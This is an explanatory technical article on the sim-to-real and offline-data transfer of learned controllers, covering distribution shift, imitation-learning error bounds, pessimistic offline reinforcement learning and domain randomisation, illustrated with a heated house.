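# How Learned Controllers Transfer from Simulation and Logged Data to Unfamiliar Conditions

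## What changes between training and use

A learned controller is a program that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for that system, using a rule learned from data rather than derived from an engineer's equations. Researchers train such controllers for legged robots, robot arms, industrial plants, high-altitude balloons and cars. Trial and error on the real machine is slow and may break it, so developers often train the controller in a simulator or on records of earlier operation, then use it in conditions that match neither. How well it works in those conditions remains an open question, especially when they differ from training in ways its developers did not foresee.

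### The vocabulary of control

When a controller heats a house, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the air and wall temperatures, the weather, and whether anybody is home. The controller has no access to most of this. It receives an *observation*, such as the reading of one thermometer in the hall, and outputs an *action*, such as the water temperature it sets for the boiler. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and the action. The developer defines good heating with a *reward*, a score for each time step that falls as discomfort and gas use rise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

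The *policy*, also called the controller here, is the rule that maps observations to actions. It may use past observations too, since an hour of readings from the hall gives information about the walls that a single reading doesn't. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, formalise this with a belief, a probability distribution over states that is updated from the history of actions and observations. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for a policy with a high expected return. An *environment* is one setting with its own distribution of data, such as one house, one robot or one configuration of a simulator.

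### Simulators and logs

A simulator computes the next state from a model of the physics. Simulated experiments are cheap, safe and repeatable, and current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. But every part of the model is approximate, and Aljalbout and colleagues trace the errors to dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

Most robot simulators introduce errors in the dynamics by treating bodies and joints as perfectly rigid. Real links bend and vibrate under load, and real joints have play. Contact is even harder to model because materials deform, friction varies with speed, and surfaces switch between sticking and slipping. Fast simulators reduce these effects to point contacts and simplified friction. Even a correct equation needs values for mass, friction and inertia, which change over time and are difficult to measure. Few simulators include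 the battery, although its voltage drops under load and reduces the available motor torque. Wear and heat are usually missing too. Simulated people mostly follow predefined motion patterns.

Sensing is another source of error. Many simulators use an ideal pinhole camera and add random noise of fixed variance, whereas a real depth sensor's noise depends on range and surface and is correlated in time. A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded torque at once, while a real one lags, has dead zones, and often sits behind filters in the vendor's closed firmware. Differences in system design include lost or delayed messages, safety stops that exist only on the real machine, and rewards that depend on exact collision data available only in the simulator.

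A log, a record of observations and actions from earlier operation, contains none of these modelling errors, because the real system produced it. But Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning from a fixed log as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the recorded operators, a policy must at some point act differently from them, and the log doesn't show what would happen then. If the residents never ran the boiler hard on a mild night, last winter's log doesn't show how far the house would overshoot. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), the training method has to estimate the value of unrecorded actions, and because it looks for the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated.

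A learner can try any action in a simulator, but the results come from approximate physics. Logged results come from the real plant, though they cover only the actions somebody took and the plant as it was then. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulators in robotics as a sign of how hard it is to learn from logs. They argue that if developers could simply train good policies from logs, there would often be little need to design high-fidelity simulators by hand.

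### Why control differs from prediction

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, each independent of the last. A weather forecast leaves the weather alone, so the assumption can hold there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that it fails for a controller, whose outputs affect its own later inputs. The probability of a whole run $\tau$ of states and actions, in the standard form that Levine and colleagues give, makes the reason visible:

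$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $T$ is the dynamics and $\pi$ is the policy. Because the policy enters at every time step, replacing the residents' habits with a trained policy changes the distribution of states, even though the house, the weather and the thermometer stay the same. An early mistake can lead the system into states missing from the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. This is called compounding error.

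Feedback can also correct a controller's errors. A controller that orders slightly too much heat soon receives a warmer reading and orders less. A learned model's accuracy on a fixed set of test inputs is therefore a poor guide to how the machine will behave, which may be better or worse than the accuracy suggests. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should judge the whole system as it runs in a feedback loop, because a learned model is only one component of it.

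### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of data in training and in use. This definition does not identify which part of the system changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it, so that each can be checked for changes. The table applies this scheme to the heated house, with a separate row for actuation.

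| What changes | Formal object | In the heated house |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | $p(s_0)$ | The family comes home to rooms at 5 °C |
| Observations | $p(o \mid s)$ | Somebody moves the thermometer next to a radiator |
| Dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Builders insulate the loft |
| Actuation | part of $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | A valve sticks, so the same order delivers less hot water |
| Task | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | A new tenant wants 23 °C |
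| Policy implementation | $\pi(a \mid s, o)$, parameters unchanged | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's numbers |

The original scheme has no row for a sticking valve. It fits most naturally under dynamics, because the same chosen action now leads to a different next state. Roboticists, including Aljalbout and colleagues, often treat it separately because the faults and the remedies lie in the motors and their electronics.

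Researchers use the word "shift" in different ways. Wibowo and colleagues reserve it for a change in one of these mechanisms, whether between training and use or during operation. Under their definition, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule change the scene without causing a shift, but a shift occurs if they start to move two cells. A new policy that merely visits states missing from the log does not cause a shift either. Levine and colleagues use "distributional shift" for that mismatch as well, and this wider usage is common. Coverage, the degree to which a log contains the states and actions that the new policy will visit, is a more exact term for the log's part in the mismatch.

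Two changes can hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that initially starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The first observation is still "left" with probability 0.7, so a monitor that checks only the frequency of observations would not detect either change until the agent moved.

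Robustness to one kind of change need not extend to another, so it matters which mechanism a test altered. Wibowo and colleagues examined published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments, and found that the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed. No method was best throughout. The available tests also cover these changes unevenly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists 55 benchmark environments, of which 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone. According to the survey, this is because recolouring or rearranging a scene is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable parameters. Policies that have to transfer from simulated to real physics need the opposite emphasis, with more tests that vary the dynamics.

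### Reality gap and performance gap

Developers speak loosely of "the gap" between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, mainly in dynamics and in perception. For the dynamics they define it as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

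where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions lie. In words: take states and actions from the real system, compare the next state that the simulator predicts with the one that really follows, and average. The perception gap has the same form, with sensor models in place of the dynamics. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. It is the difference between the expected return $J$ of that policy in the simulator and in reality:

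$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

The size of a simulator's errors and the performance a policy loses on the real system do not determine each other. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that replicating the real system exactly is impractical and also unnecessary, since a policy can transfer if it is robust to the remaining differences. For example, a simulator may get the colour of every wall wrong without harming a policy that works from joint angles. But a small error can do great damage if the policy learns to exploit it. A policy may score highly in simulation only because it relies on a flaw in the contact model, and then perform poorly on real surfaces.

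The performance gap between simulation and reality means little without the return in reality. A policy with a return of 90 in simulation and 60 in reality has a gap of 30, while a policy with a return of 40 in both has a gap of zero but is the worse controller. Aljalbout and colleagues write the aim of transfer as the smallest possible performance gap, which, taken literally, would favour the second policy. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection to using the difference between training and test scores, which is likely to be zero for a policy that acts at random.

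### Three grades of unanticipated shift

Developers prepare for the shifts they expect. They may record several winters of operation, or use domain randomisation, which means training the controller on many simulator settings drawn at random from ranges they choose. An unanticipated shift is one outside everything the developer simulated, recorded or guarded against. These shifts fall into three grades, depending on how much of the change the developer had already considered.

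- Grade one is a known factor outside its trained range. The simulator covered outdoor temperatures from −5 to 15 °C, and one night brings −18 °C.
- Grade two is a new combination of known factors. In training the house was full on cold days and empty on some mild ones, and then the family goes away in January.
- Grade three is a factor that nobody modelled. The family puts a wood stove in the hall, next to the thermometer, and the bedrooms freeze.

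The distinction between known factors comes from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which treats each factor of variation as an axis and the training settings as a region of the resulting space. The survey calls moving to values beyond that region extrapolation, and combining familiar values in an unfamiliar way combinatorial interpolation. According to the survey, a policy cannot learn that two factors vary independently if they always moved together in training. If occupancy always rose in cold weather during training, for example, the heating controller might use occupancy as a stand-in for cold weather. Work on invariance tries to remove such misleading cues.

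An unmodelled factor has no axis in that space. The closest formal idea is novelty, as defined by SAIL-ON, a programme on open worlds run by the American defence research agency DARPA. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that the programme defines novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flying over a city, whose designers cannot anticipate every obstacle it has to avoid.

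The grades describe what the developer knew, not how difficult a condition is for the controller. A stove is an unmodelled factor for a developer who never simulated one, but an out-of-range value for a developer who simulated only smaller stoves. Its heat may also resemble sunshine through a window, so a policy trained with simulated sunshine may cope with a stove that nobody thought of. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can also do badly on rare inputs when training and use share one distribution, because a finite data set held too few of them.

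### What each kind of evidence can show

Only theory can support claims about shifts that nobody has tried. A theorem holds for every shift in a stated class, including those no engineer has imagined, but not for shifts outside it. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes, one can easily construct families of environments in which success on new members is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. Whether a theorem applies in use therefore depends on whether the real change belongs to its class. Sinha and colleagues raise this doubt about methods that optimise for the worst case within an envelope of shifts, since it is often unclear how wide the envelope should be.

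In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one known mechanism, so a drop in return has an identifiable cause. But a test can include only shifts that the tester foresaw, even if they surprise the policy and perhaps its developer. The SAIL-ON evaluations partly addressed this by having different people design the changes and the agents. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 rule changes that the evaluators kept secret from the teams whose agents they tested. The changes took effect at the tenth game. Some were obvious, while others were as subtle as a die becoming biased. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports an evaluation in which the developers knew nothing about the more than 60 novelties and the evaluators knew nothing about the agent's design.

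This is a stronger test than one where developers choose the shifts themselves. However, the evaluators still had to think of each change, and they periodically released samples that helped the teams prepare for the rest. The domain was also a board game, without the friction or wear of a machine.

Testing on real hardware exposes a policy to unmodelled factors without anyone having to invent them. A policy that works on a real robot after training in simulation has coped with whichever of these factors the trial included. How unfamiliar they were depends on the project's history. The general recipe for transfer that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend ends with adjusting the simulator based on real performance and training again. After a few such rounds, the laboratory floor, which the engineers also chose, is no longer unfamiliar.

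Field operation tests transfer to unfamiliar conditions most directly, because no test plan controls the weather, customer behavior or wear on parts. But the cause of a drop in performance is harder to identify in service. It may be any of the mechanisms in the table or several at once, and Wibowo and colleagues regard inferring an unknown source from its observed effects as an unsolved problem. Operators also decide where and when to run a system and may take over when it performs poorly, so a year without failures could reflect either a robust policy or an easy route.

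## What theory says about learning from logged data

The simplest way to learn from a log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. It needs no reward and no model of the plant, only records of a person or another controller running the plant well. The literature calls this operator the expert. The cloned policy may match the expert's actions on 99.9 per cent of held-out records and still do badly in use, because its errors compound.

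### Why cloning errors compound

Suppose that a run lasts $T$ steps and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. (In this section $T$ counts steps, and $P$ stands for the dynamics.) Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone and the expert choose different actions at step $t$, in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the run. Until the first disagreement the clone has acted exactly as the expert would have, so its states follow the same distribution as the expert's. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After it, the clone may be in states missing from the log, and in the worst case it earns nothing for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Summing over the possible times of the first disagreement gives

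$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;\epsilon T^2$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ the clone and $J$ the expected return. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues add that no better bound holds in general, because in some problems a clone really does lose an amount of order $\epsilon T^2$.

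With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the expected loss would be $\epsilon T = 0.1$ if each wrong action lost one step's reward and had no further effect. The bound is $\epsilon T^2 = 10$, a tenth of the maximum total reward. This is about twice the exact expected loss when every mistake forfeits the rest of the run, which is about 4.9. The bound's growth with $T$ matters more than this factor of two, though. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles $\epsilon T$ to 0.2 and quadruples $\epsilon T^2$ to 40.

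### Asking the expert about the learner's states

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, collects the missing records. It first trains a clone on the expert's runs. The clone then operates the system, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these pairs to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that later policies never visit.

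The resulting guarantee depends on how much one wrong action can cost. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected return over the rest of the run if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and the expert takes over afterwards. The recoverability condition is that, for some number $u$,

$$Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*_t(s,a)\;\le\;u$$

for every action and every state that the learner reaches. The proof starts with a run controlled entirely by the expert and hands one more step to the learner each time. Each handover costs at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at that step, so $T$ handovers cost at most $uT\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ now measured in the learner's own states.

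A few minutes of excess heat in a house do little harm if the residents would correct it within the hour. With $u = 2$, the earlier numbers give a loss of at most 0.2. For a car beside a cliff, one steering error may ruin the rest of the run, so $u$ is of order $T$ and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger also requires an expert who remains available and a plant that an imperfect policy can safely control during training, so it cannot be used when the developer has only a fixed log.

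### When the length of the run stops mattering

The bound $\epsilon T^2$ takes the error rate per step as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies how much a clone loses after training on $n$ recorded runs, and reaches a more favourable result.

Let $p$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in a run, and let the total reward of a run lie between 0 and $R$. The loss is then at most $Rp$. The older analysis bounds $p$ by $\epsilon T$, and with $R = T$ this gives $\epsilon T^2$ again. But the recorded runs also bound $p$ directly. A candidate policy that disagrees with a deterministic expert in 10 per cent of runs has a $0.9^{100}$ chance, about 0.00003, of matching the expert throughout 100 recorded runs. That chance is the same whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand, because the extra steps on which a candidate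 could make a mistake are also extra steps on which to check it against the log.

Foster and colleagues prove a general version for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by $-\log$ of the probability it gave to each recorded action. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The horizon disappears from this bound only if neither $R$ nor $\log|\Pi|$ grows with it. $R$ stays fixed when, say, a run earns one point for reaching its goal. With a reward at every step $R = T$, and the loss grows linearly. $\log|\Pi|$ stays fixed when one network serves every step, as in nearly all practical work. A separate policy for each step would bring the quadratic growth back.

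The theorem also assumes that the candidates include the expert. If even the best candidate errs at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, then for cloning that counts wrong actions, the guarantee contains a term $RT\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ that more data cannot remove. The assumption is a serious restriction for logs of human operators, since nobody knows whether a given network can reproduce their habits. An expert who acts partly at random is also harder to copy. With a reward at every step, the number of runs needed can then grow with $T^2$, although it grows only linearly in $T$ if no single action changes the later return by much.

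In experiments on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that loss did not grow significantly as they lengthened the runs. They gave the clone the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex expert, and the loss grew.

These results narrow the case for DAgger. Under the theorem's assumptions, no method of consulting the expert can improve on cloning for every set of candidate policies, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. Consulting the expert can still help greatly in particular problems, such as when the expert's first move is hard to imitate but the correction for a wrong one is simple.

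### Continuous actions

Torques, valve positions and water temperatures are real numbers, and a clone almost never reproduces a real number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can reduce its average error on a smooth function to $1/n$ while its probability of an exact match stays at zero. The probability of a mismatch is then $p = 1$, and the bound of Foster and colleagues guarantees nothing. The loss depends on how the plant responds to small deviations.

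One might expect a stable plant to damp them. Simchowitz and colleagues assume exactly that: the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when the plant runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the learner doesn't know the dynamics. They restrict the learned policy to "simple" ones, which are smooth, use only the current state, and add at most a random noise that is the same in every state. Even so, they construct a family of problems in which every learning method loses, on at least one member,

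$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;c\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the order of error a learner can achieve on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations, $L$ and $M$ bound the slope and curvature of the policy, and $c$ is a constant. Over 100 steps, the factor $1.05^{T}$ is about 131.

A plant with one variable shows the mechanism. Let the deviation $x$ from the desired course follow $x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the command, $\rho$ is slightly above 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert never strays from the course, so the demonstrations don't show the sign of $\xi$. Near zero, any smooth policy behaves like $u = kx$, so each step multiplies the deviation by $\rho+k$ or $-\rho+k$, depending on that sign. For any $k$, one of these factors has magnitude at least $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.05$, a deviation of 0.001 can grow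 to 0.13 in 100 steps. This plant is unstable by itself, but the full proof uses a pair of stable two-dimensional plants. The demonstrations on the two plants look identical, but each expert's corrections would destabilise the other plant.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies by behavior cloning on such a system, the policies performed worse when run as training went on, even though their error on held-out records fell. Random commands did better than all the learned policies because the plant damped them.

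The three results are compatible. Ross and Bagnell bound the loss for a given rate of wrong actions, and Foster and colleagues show when learning from a log makes even one wrong action in a run unlikely. Simchowitz and colleagues study the case where slightly wrong actions are inevitable. Their theorem concerns the worst plants in a family, so it doesn't conflict with the walker experiment, where the loss stayed flat even though the actions were continuous.

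Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that prevent the exponential growth. If the expert's states are spread widely enough, for instance because somebody added noise to the commands during recording, the log shows how the expert corrects deviations, and ordinary cloning works with a moderate dependence on $T$. The construction also does not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time. But if the plant is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

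### Learning from recorded rewards

Cloning aims only to equal the expert. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards and tries to do better, by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each record consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The Bellman update moves the estimate towards

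$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The record supplies $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum runs over all actions in $s'$, including those that no operator ever took there. For these actions the network extrapolates.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimates. Suppose that ten actions are all worth 0 and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. The update copies this excess into the value of the preceding state, and from there into earlier ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess that recurs at every step can accumulate to 100 times its size. An agent that learns by trial would take the overrated action, receive less reward than estimated and lower the estimate, but an agent that learns only from a fixed log can't test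 the action this way.

Theorists measure the exposure to this problem with a coverage coefficient,

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ would spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of such records in the log. If the policy would spend half its time on something that makes up 1 per cent of the log, $C^{\pi}$ is at least 50. If the log contains no example of something the policy would do, $C^{\pi}$ is infinite. The early guarantees required strong coverage, in effect a log that explores everything. According to *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026), recent theory has widely adopted pessimism to weaken this requirement.

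### Pessimism

A pessimistic method replaces each policy's estimated return with a cautious figure $\hat J(\pi)$ that, with high probability, lies below the true return. It then picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest cautious figure. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)$$

The first step holds because $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is no higher than $J(\hat\pi)$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest cautious estimate. The loss relative to $\pi$ is thus at most the amount by which the method underestimates $\pi$. In typical theorems this amount is proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$, so the log needs to cover only the policy we hope to match. A coverage coefficient of 50 requires 50 times as many records as a coefficient of 1.

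One way to put pessimism into practice is to keep the new policy close to the logged behaviour $\beta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\beta(\cdot\mid s)\right)\le\kappa$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\kappa$ is the permitted difference, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. An action that never occurs under $\beta$ would make the divergence infinite, so the constraint excludes it.

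Conservative Q-learning leaves the policy free and lowers the suspect estimates instead. It chooses $Q$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ is the target of the Bellman update and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is close to the highest estimate in the state. Say that the operators always took an action with an estimated value of 5 and never took an alternative with an estimate of 8. The penalty, before weighting, is then about 3.05. If the alternative's estimate were 2, the penalty would be only 0.05. Training therefore reduces an unlogged action's value mainly when it exceeds the values of logged ones. Too large an $\alpha$ makes the policy little more than a clone, and too small an $\alpha$ leaves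 the overestimation in place.

### What the operator knew and the log omits

Coverage and pessimism deal with actions that are rare in the log. Even when an action appears thousands of times, the log can be misleading if the operators acted on information that nobody recorded, a problem statisticians call hidden confounding.

Suppose the residents of the house light a wood stove on half of all cold nights. They set the boiler low when the stove is lit and high when it isn't, so the house is always comfortable. The log records the outdoor temperature, the boiler setting and the comfort level, but not whether the stove was lit. In the log, the house is comfortable every time the boiler is set low on a cold night, and the low setting uses less gas, so a reward-maximising policy will always choose it. The house will then be cold on the half of cold nights when the stove isn't lit.

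In symbols, let $z$ be the unrecorded factor. The log estimates the first of these two averages, while a controller that can't observe $z$ needs the second:

$$\sum_{z}p(z\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z}p(z\mid s)\,r(s,a,z)$$

They differ because the recorded action carries information about $z$ (a low setting implies a fire), and it no longer does when the controller chooses the action. More records of the same kind only make the wrong average more precise. Pessimism doesn't help either, since both settings are common in the log and their estimates have little statistical uncertainty. A clone does somewhat better but still fails. The two settings are equally common in the log on cold nights, so the clone copies that mixture and leaves the house cold on a quarter of those nights. It may also learn to rely on a misleading cue that happened to accompany the fires, which is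 the problem behind the experiments on causal confusion. The developer can fix the log by recording the stove, or by having the residents choose the setting at random on some nights, which breaks the link between setting and fire.

### When the plant has changed

All the guarantees above assume that the logged system is the system in use. Pessimism relies on the inequality $\hat J(\hat\pi)\le J(\hat\pi)$, which a log can support only for the return in the logged system. If builders insulate the loft after the log ends, the log still contains many consistent records of the boiler running hard, so a pessimistic method barely discounts them. An uncertainty penalty that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 1% of its one-record value after 10,000 records, even if all of them predate the insulation.

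When the dynamics differ but the rewards stay the same, a standard bound on the resulting error is

$$\left|J_N(\pi)-J_M(\pi)\right|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and $\Delta$ is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions $P_M$ and $P_N$, that is, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The number of records doesn't appear. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the highest possible return is 100, and a $\Delta$ of just 0.01 already allows an error of 99. Real losses can be severe too: if the change brings a 1 per cent chance per step of a permanent breakdown, a policy that used to earn 100 earns about 50. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example for feedback control, with two plants that are stable by themselves and two policies that each keep one plant stable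 and destabilise the other.

Some recent work allows the policy to face different dynamics from those that produced the log, a setting that *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) calls off-dynamics reinforcement learning. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) combines such a log with new interaction in the changed environment, and analyses how the size of the change and the coverage of the log together determine whether the old data are informative. It discusses an earlier algorithm that can do worse than learning from scratch when the change is large, and suggests that pessimism is not the best way to use old data when the learner can still experiment. These methods need a period of learning on the new plant, so they provide little evidence about zero-shot transfer.

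Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, allow the dynamics to change arbitrarily and do no further training after deployment. They show that if the expert visits entirely different states in $N$ than in $M$, even an infinite log from $M$ doesn't determine the right actions in $N$, so they let the policy stop. Their learner receives the expert's states and actions from $M$, but only the expert's states from $N$, as dashcam footage shows a road but not the steering.

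The algorithm collects all candidate policies that fit the log from $M$ and picks one to act. It then uses the recordings from $N$ to select a small group of the others as validators, and the acting policy stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. Twenty validators can be enough to ensure that, on average, at most 5 per cent of the recorded runs would continue past the point where a given candidate first disagrees. For deterministic policies and $n$ runs from each environment, the probability of stopping in $M$ and the loss before stopping in $N$ (as a fraction of the largest possible cost) both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, however much the dynamics of $M$ and $N$ differ.

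This guarantee covers only what happens before the policy stops. The policy may stop almost at once in $N$, and Goel and colleagues can bound how often it does so only when the change in dynamics is also bounded. Either stopping must be safe, as it may be for a car that can pull over, or an expert must be ready to take control. When commands are real-valued, a test for exact agreement would halt the machine almost immediately, because two fitted policies rarely output exactly the same torque. Nobody has to predict what form the change will take, but the method needs recordings of the expert in the changed environment.

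## What theory says about training in randomised simulators

A learner in a simulator can try every action that a log lacks, so the main difficulty shifts from coverage to setting the simulator's parameters. Nobody knows the right values for parameters such as floor friction or motor strength, and domain randomisation is a popular response.

### Three ways to deal with an unknown parameter

In domain randomisation, the developer first decides which parameters to vary and chooses a range for each. At the start of every training episode the program draws a value for each parameter, usually uniformly from its range, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The policy acts in the resulting simulator without receiving these values. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy according to the rewards, and the next episode starts with a fresh draw. Over many episodes this procedure searches for

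$$\pi_{\text{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\left[J_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the list of parameter values, $\nu$ is the distribution that the developer chose, and $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return in the simulator with those values.

System identification estimates $\theta$ from measurements of the real system, and the developer then designs the policy for the one simulator that fits best. Robust control assumes only that $\theta$ lies in some uncertainty set $\Theta$, and maximises the worst-case return, $\min_{\theta\in\Theta}J_\theta(\pi)$.

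The worst case has a convenient recursive form in a robust Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. The robust version allows a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of such probabilities for each state and action, and the best guaranteed value satisfies the robust Bellman equation

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

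The minimum applies separately at each state and action. A policy computed this way may guard against a floor that is slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever it turns, although no single floor is both. Using separate minimums makes the calculation easier, but it also makes the policy more cautious than the original problem requires.

A plant with one variable allows a comparison of the three methods. Let the deviation from the desired value follow

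$$x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)+b\,u(t)$$

where $u$ is the command and $b$, the strength of the actuator, lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Without control the deviation grows by 20 per cent per step. If measurements put $b$ at 1, system identification leads to $u=-1.2x$, which removes the deviation in one step. The same command gives the fastest guaranteed decay over the whole range, so a robust designer would choose it too. Minimising the average squared deviation after one step, with $b$ uniform over the range, gives almost the same answer, $u=-1.11x$.

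The methods differ more when the measurements are poor. Suppose the measurements give an estimate of 0.6 for $b$ when its true value is 1.2. System identification then produces the controller $u=-2x$, which multiplies the deviation by $-1.2$ at every step, so the plant diverges. The other two controllers keep the plant stable.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) analyses this trade-off for plants with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With many measurements, domain randomisation approaches the best possible cost as fast as system identification does, if the developer chooses the sampling distribution well. The bound for robust control shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, a faster rate than earlier proofs gave, but it remains larger by an amount that depends on the plant. The paper conjectures that this difference comes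 from the caution of worst-case design. Robust control has the advantage when measurements are few, because it can stabilise a plant from a coarse estimate.

### Why the policy needs memory

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2021), Chen, Hu and colleagues model the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. They assume that the real system is one of these processes, but that nobody knows which. Domain randomisation draws one process at the start of each episode and hides its identity from the policy, which makes the problem a latent Markov decision process. The hidden identity affects what happens next, so the best policy generally depends on the whole history of the episode.

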